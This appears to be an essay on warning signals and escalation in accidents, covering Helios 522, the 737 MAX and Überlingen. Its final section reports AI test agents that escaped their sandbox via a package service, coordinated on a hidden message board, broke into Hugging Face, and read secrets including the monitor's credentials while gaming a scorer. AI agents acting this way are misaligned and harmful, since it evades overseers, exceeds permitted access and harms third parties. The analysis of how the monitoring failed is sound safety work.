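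Within about half a minute, the crew had disconnected and reconnected the autopilot, then disconnected the autothrottle, pulled back the throttles and reconnected the autothrottle. The board interpreted these actions as a response to a take-off warning. Captains test the horn on the ground by advancing the throttles, and many pilots never hear it in flight. The board considered whether the captain, a German speaking English under stress, had understood what the horn meant but called it by its more familiar name, but his handling of the throttles makes that unlikely.

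Two more alerts followed at around 17,000 to 18,000 ft. The air had become too thin to cool the electronics properly, which turned on lights marked OFF for the equipment cooling fans. The passenger oxygen masks dropped, as they do at a cabin altitude of about 14,000 ft, which turned on a light marked PASS OXY ON. Either event would trigger the amber "master caution" light, which directs the pilots to the overhead panel. The board could not tell which came first. Nobody cancelled the master caution for 53 seconds, so the second event could not trigger it again. A pilot who looked up and saw the cooling lights had an apparent explanation for the caution, and nothing prompted them to look for another.

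At 06:14:11 the captain radioed the airline's dispatcher and reported a take-off configuration warning and a problem with the equipment cooling. The dispatcher could not understand him and handed the call to the ground engineer who had done the leak test. The engineer said that the dispatcher did not tell him what the captain had reported.

The captain told the engineer that both his cooling lights were "off". He probably meant that the lights labelled OFF were on. The engineer did not know about the label and replied that this was normal, because the lights are dark when the fans work. According to the engineer's statement to the Cypriot police five days later, he then asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was set to AUTO. The captain asked where the cooling circuit breakers were, and the engineer told him they were behind the captain's seat.

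The question about AUTO would have exposed the fault, but the evidence that the engineer asked it is weak. The board's summary of his first written statement, made immediately after the accident, does not include it, and nobody recorded calls on the company frequency. The board accepted his later account and inferred that he was worried about the selector.

The last transmission ended at 06:20:21, nearly eight minutes after the horn began, when the aircraft was at 28,900 ft. More than two hours later, the pilot of a Greek F-16 looked into the cockpit and saw that the captain's seat was empty. The board thinks the captain may have got up to check the circuit breakers, which would have taken him away from the oxygen mask beside his seat.

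Lack of oxygen gradually dulls judgement before it causes unconsciousness. According to FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report*, the cabin altitude rose almost in line with the aircraft's height. The gap widened during the climb, and the board calculated a cabin altitude of about 24,000 ft when the aircraft was cruising at 34,000 ft. The board could not determine when the captain's thinking began to suffer, so even a well-worded question might have failed by the end of the call.

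### Why the questions did not find the fault

| Fact | Who had it | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Horn sounding in flight | Pilots; the dispatcher, as a take-off warning | High cabin altitude |
| Cooling lights on | Pilots; the engineer understood the reverse | Thin air or failed fans |
| Passenger masks down | Cabin crew and passengers; a light in the cockpit | Cabin altitude above about 14,000 ft |
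| Overnight pressure test | Ground engineer | A selector in the wrong position |
| Selector at MAN | Anyone who looked at the panel | The direct reason for the fault |

High cabin altitude explained the horn, the cooling lights and the masks, whereas a take-off configuration fault would explain only the horn and failed fans only the lights. Nobody on the call was comparing explanations. The captain had settled on the cooling system and was asking where to find a part. The engineer had the best reason to suspect the selector but had not heard about the horn. If the dispatcher had passed that on, the engineer might have wondered why a warning designed for the ground was sounding at 16,000 ft.

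The engineer's question, if he asked it, gave the captain no reason to stop what he was doing. "What does your cabin altitude gauge read?" would have been better, because the captain could have answered by reading out a number, without diagnosing the problem. An instruction to put on masks and level off before discussing anything else would have been better still, because it was safe whatever the cause. But the engineer's job was to answer technical questions, and he had no authority to give that order.

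The cabin crew knew that the masks were down and the aircraft was still climbing. Their procedures told them to put on the nearest mask, stay strapped in and wait for the pilots to descend and make an announcement. Helios, like much of the industry, had no procedure for them to follow if the climb continued. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, so no one knows whether the crew tried to call the pilots earlier. At about 08:49, just before the first engine ran out of fuel, a flight attendant who held a commercial pilot's licence entered the cockpit. He made several Mayday calls without pressing the transmit key.

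The aircraft's silence was also a sign of trouble. Controllers in Nicosia got no answer from 06:30 and telephoned a colleague in Athens, but did not send the formal message for a radio failure. The Athens radar controller said that nobody told him. He first called the flight at 07:12, about 35 minutes after it had entered his airspace without reporting. International rules required him to act within a "reasonable period", which Greece later limited to three minutes. The board found that the controllers' actions did not contribute to the accident, since the pilots had probably been unconscious for most of that time.

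### Ten earlier reports of the same mistake

The board searched American databases of incident reports and found ten in which 737 crews admitted mistaking the cabin altitude horn for the take-off warning, at least briefly. In nine other reports, seven of them about 737s, the crew had taken off with the pressurisation selector in manual. Three of the nine pilots said maintenance work had left it there. Crews had therefore made both of the Helios errors before, in separate incidents, and recovered.

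Boeing put the 737's rate of pressurisation problems at 2.7 reports per million departures, lower than the 4.9 to 8.5 for three other groups of airliners. But that rate counts all pressurisation problems, and the risk from the horn was that a crew would misdiagnose one.

In Norway in 2001, the crew of a 737-700 decided that the horn was a false take-off warning and pulled its circuit breaker to silence it. They realised their mistake only when the light for the passenger masks came on at 25,000 ft. Norwegian investigators recommended that the operator, the authorities and Boeing evaluate the use of one horn for two warnings and the lack of a warning light. Boeing replied in December 2002 that the horn had not changed since the first 737 in 1967, and that it was considering an optional message display for newer models. Irish investigators also asked for a light, and in June 2003 Boeing told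 them it had no plans to offer one. In December 2004 an American reporting programme sent Boeing an alert about a crew who had avoided the mistake because the first officer happened to remember the horn's second meaning.

Boeing relied mainly on procedures. In 2003 it revised the checklist for a cabin altitude warning so that the first step was to put on oxygen masks. That is the right first step, but a crew reaches it only after recognising the horn as a cabin altitude warning. Boeing had also approved a training manual passage explaining the difference between the two warnings. The passage was due out in October 2005, two months after the accident.

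These measures may have had some effect. A Boeing review found 74 incidents from 1998 to 2004 in which the cabin altitude horn sounded, and in 29 of them the passenger masks also dropped. According to Boeing, the share with dropped masks fell over the period, which suggests that crews were recognising the problem sooner. But the board judged the measures inadequate.

In 2011 the FAA ordered operators of the older models, from the 737-100 to the 737-500, to fit separate cockpit lights for cabin altitude and take-off configuration. American operators had until March 2014. The lights did not require a better sensor, because separate circuits for the two conditions were already triggering the same horn.

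### Warning, caution and advisory

The FAA had meanwhile rewritten its general rule for cockpit alerts, which dated from 1977 and was mostly about the colours of lights. The version in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires every alert to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what to do, if anything. Crews must be able to notice and understand each alert in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. The alert must stop when the condition does.

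The rule sorts alerts by urgency:

| Level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Perhaps later | Any except red or green |

These levels depend on what the pilot has to do, which regulators have to work out for each failure. When EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, considered the loss of guidance information during an approach, its specialists concluded that pilots would need to know immediately but not always to act immediately, so the failure did not always meet the definition of a warning.

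Designers must rank warnings and cautions within each level where necessary. According to guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013), both must also reach the crew through at least two senses, with one unique tone for master warnings and another for master cautions. The horn on Helios 522 alerted the pilots by sound alone, and the same sound was also used for a different condition. An amber caution then drew their attention to the cooling fans while the more urgent warning was still sounding.

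The rule also requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. If the alerting system itself fails and the noise makes it hard to fly, the crew must have a way to silence it that they could not operate by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. Crews must normally be able to silence genuine alerts too. The 737-300 had a button to silence the cabin altitude horn, but it was next to the pressurisation controls, so a crew would have had to know what the horn meant to look for the button there.

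The FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which the agency still lists as active, describes ways to show that a design complies. According to the US Department of Transportation, manufacturers may have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts. Boeing's tests of one failure on the 737 MAX did not include such a combination.

### Several alerts and no named cause on the 737 MAX

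Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the airflow. A flight-control function called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down.

The same bad reading set off other alerts. On the Lion Air flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert had its own procedure, and none named the sensor or MCAS. The aircraft had a message for disagreement between the two sensors, but Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.

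The NTSB's recommendation report of September 2019 examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and immediately counter it with the controls and the trim, using a memorised procedure if necessary. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surfaces as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the shaking column or the disagree messages along with the nose-down movement. The NTSB compared the assumption with the two accident flights and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

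The crew of that earlier flight had switched off the electric trim. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance entry listed the disagree messages but left out the shaking column and the trim problem. The next crew received an incomplete report, and the engineers had less reason to look for a serious fault.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure could cause. It also called for standards for diagnostic tools that would show pilots more clearly what failure indications mean and which take priority.

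In November 2020 the FAA required new MAX software that compares both sensors, along with a working disagree message on every aircraft. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed that December, the FAA could not certify a new airliner type from 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions.

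The deadline would have applied to two unfinished versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10. Days before it took effect, Congress voted to exempt designs whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law, and the president signed the exemption on 29 December 2022. In exchange, Congress required all MAX aircraft to have an additional computed check on the sensors and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and existing aircraft starting three years after. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since pilots who fly several versions of the 737 could be confused by different alerting systems. But it also means that the MAX, whose accidents prompted the law, does not have to meet the law's main requirement.

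### When an alert should name the cause

An alert can indicate a condition, a cause or an action. On Helios 522, the condition was high cabin altitude, the cause was a pressurization selector set to manual, and the first action was to put on oxygen masks. A light indicating high cabin altitude would have been enough for the crew to start the right checklist. It would also have been unlikely to be wrong, because the aircraft measured cabin pressure directly.

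Naming the cause is riskier because the same condition could have come from a leaking door or from switches that shut off the air supply. A message that gave the selector as the cause would have misled a crew with one of those faults. When the Greek board suggested changing the colour of the green MANUAL light, Boeing raised a related concern that a different colour could make pilots think another failure had occurred.

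On the MAX, the shaking column wrongly indicated a specific condition, an approaching stall. A more detailed diagnostic message based on the same sensor could have been just as wrong and more persuasive. The sensor disagreement message avoids this problem because it does not identify which sensor has failed. It is uncertain but not vague, a distinction drawn earlier with the engineer and her pressure gauge. It also gives the crew a reason to doubt the other alerts.

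How sure a machine should be before it names a cause depends on what the crew will do about it. Let q be the probability that the named cause is right, G the benefit of acting on it at once, and H the harm of doing so when it is wrong. Acting at once is worthwhile when

qG > (1 − q)H, or equivalently q > H/(G + H).

If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, as shutting down a healthy engine might, q has to exceed about 95%. If the harm is a hundredth of the benefit, a q of 1% is high enough. Putting on an oxygen mask is close to the second case, so an alert for high cabin altitude can safely include that instruction even when the cause is unknown.

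Commands are therefore most justified when the deadline is short and the action is safe under every likely explanation. Collision-avoidance systems, for example, issue commands to climb or descend. When the crew has more time, or the remedy is more dangerous, the alert should show the measured condition and the readings behind any diagnosis, so that the crew can check the diagnosis before acting.

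## A machine's instruction the controller did not know about: Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided at about 34,900 ft near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Nobody survived. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, collision-avoidance equipment had instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev crew descended too, because an air traffic controller in Zurich had just told them to. He did not know about the equipment's instructions to either crew.

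In the earlier cases, a better report should have led someone to act, for instance by stopping a train. A controller who receives a report of a collision-avoidance order should instead give that aircraft no further instructions to climb, descend or turn.

### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the American version of an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, tracks their positions and heights, and calculates the time until the closest approach. It uses no ground equipment, so it can still work when a controller makes a mistake.

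*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), describes two kinds of message. One is the traffic advisory, which above 20,000 ft comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. The crew hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre on this message alone.

A resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds if the aircraft are still due to pass too close. It usually orders a climb or descent at 1,500 ft a minute, and the pilot should start within five seconds. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one orders a climb, the other orders a descent. They can later order a faster climb or descent, and the message "clear of conflict" marks the end of the advisory. Some resolution advisories only tell the pilot to monitor the vertical speed, which may require no change of path.

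An order to climb is therefore less self-contained than an order to put on an oxygen mask, because its safety depends on the other crew following a matching order. It can become dangerous if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of what it was told.

### The last fifty seconds

The aircraft were approaching at right angles at the same height. Zurich controlled that part of German airspace under an agreement between the Swiss and German air traffic services.

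| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory | 50 |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 ft | 43 |
| 21:34:56 | Resolution advisories order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it | 29 |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's equipment orders a faster descent | 22 |
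| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" | 13 |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's equipment orders a faster climb | 8 |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | 0 |

The controller's first order took almost eight seconds to say and ended just as the advisories sounded. The Tupolev pilots had already begun to descend. Their copilot, who was in a rear seat and had no duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down". The controller's second order appeared to confirm that choice. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

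Both aircraft descended, one on the controller's order and the other on its TCAS advisory. The BFU concluded that they would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories accurately, and that the controller's late order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also called obeying air traffic control one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS an additional aid. International guidance left pilots to use their best judgement and did not cover cases where a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory. The investigators think the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. His mention of crossing traffic gave the crew good reason to think he understood the conflict, and they could not have known that he was unaware of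 the advisory.

TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 ft apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost together and never met that condition. According to a simulation by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, a modification that developers had already prepared would have produced a reversal. The Boeing crew could then have avoided the collision by following the reversed instruction.

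### A report 23 seconds after the advisory

The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory shortly before the traffic advisory, so the captain had to fly the descent alone. The controller's exchange with the Tupolev then occupied the frequency, which meant the contradictory order helped delay the report that might have exposed the contradiction. The crew called as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the advisory. They used the flight number of another route they flew regularly, which made the call a little less clear.

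The controller did not hear the Boeing crew's call. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and moved to the next workstation to deal with an Airbus arriving late at Friedrichshafen. The Airbus crew's call overlapped with the Boeing's. He was working two radio frequencies through loudspeakers, so he could not use a headset.

The report "TCAS descent" gave the reason for the manoeuvre and its direction. Since TCAS coordinates its orders between aircraft, the report also implied that the Tupolev had probably received an order to climb. But it came only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubts that the controller could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. His radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24.

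### Warnings on the ground

Engineers were reorganising Zurich's airspace sectors that night, and the controllers' screens were running in a reduced mode that disabled the visual conflict alert. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know it was off, and nothing on the system indicated this, so a missing alert looked the same on his screen as an absence of conflict.

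An audible alert still worked and sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. It sounded only once and required no acknowledgement. Even if the controller had heard it, it would have warned him of a conflict he thought he had just resolved.

The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off from 21:23, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, which kept his attention away from the other two aircraft.

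At 21:33:24, a conflict alert did reach a controller in Karlsruhe, whose centre was due to receive the Boeing next. Controllers there tried 11 times to telephone Zurich, starting 12 seconds later. The BFU calculates that an ordinary order to descend, given by 21:33:49, would have preserved the required separation. If the first call had got through immediately, the controllers would have had 13 seconds to explain the problem and give that order.

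The direct lines were working again by 21:34:37, but three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen went unanswered before the collision. Nobody had told the Zurich controller that the lines were working, and the investigators think this is very probably why he did not respond. Zurich's manual also required someone to warn neighbouring centres before the lines were switched off, but it did not specify who.

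Controllers at Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The investigators defended the decision not to broadcast, because it was unclear whether either crew was listening and a third voice might have confused everyone. That concern is reasonable, but the rule had no exception for this situation.

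A second person in Zurich could have compensated for several of these failures. The other controller on the night shift was resting in a lounge, a practice managers had tolerated for years. A technical expert and an additional system manager were in the control room, but the controller did not know they could help him. The investigators counted the staffing among the systemic causes of the accident, along with incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS.

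### What the pilot must report and when the controller must hold back

International rules in 2002 covered the Boeing's situation. A pilot who departed from a controller's instruction because of a resolution advisory had to tell the controller as soon as practicable, give the direction of the deviation, and later report when it had ended. Once the pilot had reported the deviation, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reported a return to the cleared route and height, but could still provide information about other traffic.

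This criterion required a report only when a crew deviated from the controller's instruction, and the Tupolev crew had not. They were descending despite a TCAS advisory to climb. This was the most important fact the controller lacked, but the rule did not require them to report it. Standard phraseology had no wording for the situation either. The BFU considered such wording unnecessary because a crew should always follow the advisory. That is a sound rule for flying, but a reporting rule also has to work when someone makes the wrong choice. If the crew had said "TCAS says climb, we are descending", the controller would have learned much more than he did from their acknowledgement.

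The rules also ended the controller's responsibility before he could know it had ended. Once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, he was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. His duty not to interfere began only when the pilot reported the manoeuvre. Until then, he could go on issuing instructions in good faith, as he did at 21:35:03.

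EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007) notes that pilots sometimes followed a controller's clearance instead of an advisory, even though the rules specifically told them not to. So although pilots needed a clearer rule, controllers still needed to know about advisories.

### Sending the advisory to the controller's screen

The obvious remedy was to send TCAS resolution advisories directly to controllers instead of relying on pilots to report them. The equipment in 2002 could already transmit advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated the function. Danish investigators had suggested considering it in 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen, and the German investigators recommended developing it after Überlingen. EUROCONTROL studied the idea, known as "RA downlink", from 2003 to 2007.

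A technical study found it feasible using Mode S radars, which can collect the data from an aircraft's transponder. The radars already supported these messages, so the main expense would be changing the software at control centres.

The strongest argument for a downlink is speed. In 2005 the research company QinetiQ built a mathematical model that added up the delays before a controller learns of an advisory, including the radar's rotation and the time a person takes to understand a message. With radio reports alone, a controller handling aircraft at cruising height would learn of the advisory after 30 seconds on average. With a Mode S downlink, the controller would learn of it within nine seconds in 95% of cases.

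These estimates come from a model rather than from real encounters. A resolution advisory at that height comes only about 35 seconds before the closest approach, so an average delay of 30 seconds leaves about five seconds. The Boeing crew called after 23 seconds, which was not unusually late by that standard.

At Überlingen, a downlink with a nine-second delay would have shown the advisories on the controller's screen by 21:35:05, two seconds after he began repeating his order and 27 seconds before the collision. No downlink could have prevented his first order, which he gave before TCAS issued the advisories. Staying silent after that would not have cancelled the order. To help the Tupolev crew, he would have had to withdraw it or tell them to follow TCAS. A rule that only requires controllers to stop giving instructions therefore does not cover orders they have already given.

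### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, controllers watched recorded scenarios with advisories on their screens. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) records that 30 controllers from ten European centres took part in November 2003. Most saw clear benefits and expected to give fewer contradictory instructions. They could not control the simulated traffic, so the experiment recorded their opinions of the display but did not test whether it improved their work.

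In a second experiment, between October 2005 and January 2006, 12 controllers handled simulated traffic. The researchers varied whether the display was present and whether the pilot's report was timely or delayed. In 48 runs, controllers twice gave an aircraft an instruction that contradicted its advisory, both times without the display. This is the expected direction, but it is weak evidence, because if half the runs had the display and it made no difference, two such errors in separate runs would both occur without it about one time in four.

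The controllers also understood the encounters better with the display. EUROCONTROL's report on the experiment found that they remembered more about advisories that resulted from a pilot's or controller's mistake, with no evidence that they neglected other traffic. But the final report on the whole project warned that the display may have improved their understanding while reducing their attention to less urgent aircraft. An extra urgent message leaves a supervisor less time for everything else, so this possibility deserves a larger test.

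A parallel trial covered approach control, which handles aircraft flying lower and closer together near airports. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) describes it as an initial experiment with four controllers. The researchers found it hard to bring simulated aircraft close enough to trigger an advisory without making the traffic unrealistic.

None of these studies established how often real pilots reported late, incompletely or not at all. EUROCONTROL had started the project because of such reports, but existing records were fragmentary and relied largely on voluntary reporting. It proposed using Mode S radars to record advisories and comparing them with radar tracks and control-centre data. This would have measured the problem directly, including how often pilots disobeyed an advisory.

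### False advisories and unclear responsibility

A safety assessment based on expert workshops and an analysis of controllers' tasks found a probable net benefit, provided the system met safety requirements. Three problems were hard to solve: the screen might show an advisory that never occurred, show a real one that required no departure from the clearance (such as an instruction to monitor vertical speed), or contradict what the pilot said by radio.

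False reports are especially awkward when the required response is to hold back. A needless train stop causes delay, but a controller who falls silent because of a false advisory may withhold an instruction that two converging aircraft need. Leaving out advisories that require no manoeuvre would reduce unnecessary messages, but the concept EUROCONTROL tested included every type of advisory.

That concept also kept the pilot's spoken report and left everyone's responsibilities unchanged. A controller could therefore see an advisory before the pilot reported it and have no clear rule about what to do. Similarly, the desk analyst at Norfolk Southern had a message on his screen that did not require him to stop the train.

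In September 2006, EUROCONTROL's safety team asked for more research, including on controllers' legal responsibility once advisories appeared on their screens. The project had recommended reviewing the international procedures, which the safety assessment considered inconsistent, but dropped the recommendation after another advisory team objected in October to revising them. In November, a third team listed the missing review among its reasons for caution. It also questioned the costs, the benefits and the system's reliability in dense traffic, and opposed early introduction without agreed procedures.

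Its caution about procedures was justified, because a faster message does not settle who is in charge. But the objection to reviewing the procedures made that question harder to answer, and the rules were already unclear without a downlink.

EUROCONTROL's *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* records that a later project, PASS, took up some of the recommendations. The idea then went to SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* describes simulations at Langen in Germany, listed under its 2014 release. The simulations confirmed that the display was feasible, but did not settle the best procedure, the contribution to safety or the screen design. The researchers collected no quantitative results because their tools could not reproduce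 authentic advisories, a problem that recordings of real encounters would avoid. Much the same difficulty had limited the approach-control trial eight years earlier.

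## AI agents that attacked a real company: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that they were its own.

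The controller at Überlingen could not see the orders that TCAS had given the two crews, but OpenAI's staff had much more information. One OpenAI team saw an agent behaving in a similar way more than six weeks before the attack, and responders investigated two more alerts before the attack began.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, analyses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their remit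 excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so the record of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes almost entirely from the company itself.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by attacking a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

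Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited weaknesses in the same service to reach the internet.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to sort the transcripts and could check only some of that work, so the counts are approximate.

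OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had.

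### Three warnings before the attack

Agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, during training. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the package service. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's report covers this in one sentence and does not identify the team or specify whether it told anyone else or had any duty to.

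The second warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test, much as a noise in a cabin looked normal to JR West's dispatchers. But the responders had also found agents communicating and moving through the network in unintended ways. The previous evening, agents had gained administrator access to the package service. The responders apparently missed this. According to OpenAI, staff found the evidence only on 5 July.

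By then the agents had overloaded the service and it had failed. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the weakness. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair to the service was quick and competent, but it did not change the tasks or the models. The internal model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access existed, and its agents soon found a new way to leave messages. Agents reached the internet through the replacement service at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after it came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

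OpenAI says that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. The people who decided whether the runs could restart either did not know about it or did not understand its importance. Controllers similarly lost information about Avianca 52's fuel problem as they handed the flight from one to the next.

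Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert was one that it failed to act on. OpenAI's responders read the alert, investigated it and understood much of what was happening, whereas the analyst at East Palestine never saw his.

| Date | What the signal showed | Who received it | What they did |
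|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board; forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI's report does not say |
| 27 June | A port sweep, traced to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's on-call responders | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A failed service under unauthorised control | OpenAI's incident responders | Repaired the service; runs resumed on 7 July |
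| By 13 July | Several linked signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face | Cut off the attackers |
| 16 July | A public notice of an attack by unknown AI agents | Anyone who read it, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the runs after five and a half hours |

Neither report quotes a rule requiring anyone to stop a run after any of OpenAI's own alerts. OpenAI had an incident response plan but is only now writing the part that specifies which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate. In the terms used for the railway cases, it had working detectors and people to read them, but no clear threshold for escalation.

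### Two companies investigate one attack

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on the company's systems. They then copied private source code and collected more credentials. OpenAI's chronology lists no alert at OpenAI between the restart on 7 July and 19 July.

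Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It used a language model to sort through its security data, and several signals together revealed the attack, whereas JR West's crews had checked each symptom separately. Hugging Face does not say how many false alarms its system normally produces, or how long the agents had been inside before a person looked at the alert. The attack took place mostly over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its earlier response was slower than it wanted.

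The company announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the incident to law enforcement. The announcement mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events but gave no technical detail that would have let another company recognise its own systems.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face said on 20 July that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the address. If it was before 17 July, the companies might have established the connection three days sooner if Hugging Face had asked in that first conversation whether OpenAI recognised any of the addresses. Victims have good reasons to keep such details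 out of a public notice, but they can share them privately with a company that contacts them.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a Sunday, the monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. The secrets included the monitoring tool's own credentials. There is no evidence that the agents used these to disable the tool, but an agent that could do so could also prevent anyone from receiving a report.

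On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. This was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

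A supervisor with the authority to stop a system also needs to know everywhere it is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of internal models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company.

### What the agents told people

No agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues searched for cases in which an agent considered reporting the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six, less than half a percent of the transcripts.

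One agent noticed exposed credentials but decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach a person and did not look for one. After recognising a serious security breach, one wrote, "We can notify? No user." The published accounts contain no mention of an instruction to report misconduct by other agents, or of a channel for doing so. A channel might have changed little, since most agents that recognised the problem joined in anyway, but it would have been the easiest option for the few that hesitated.

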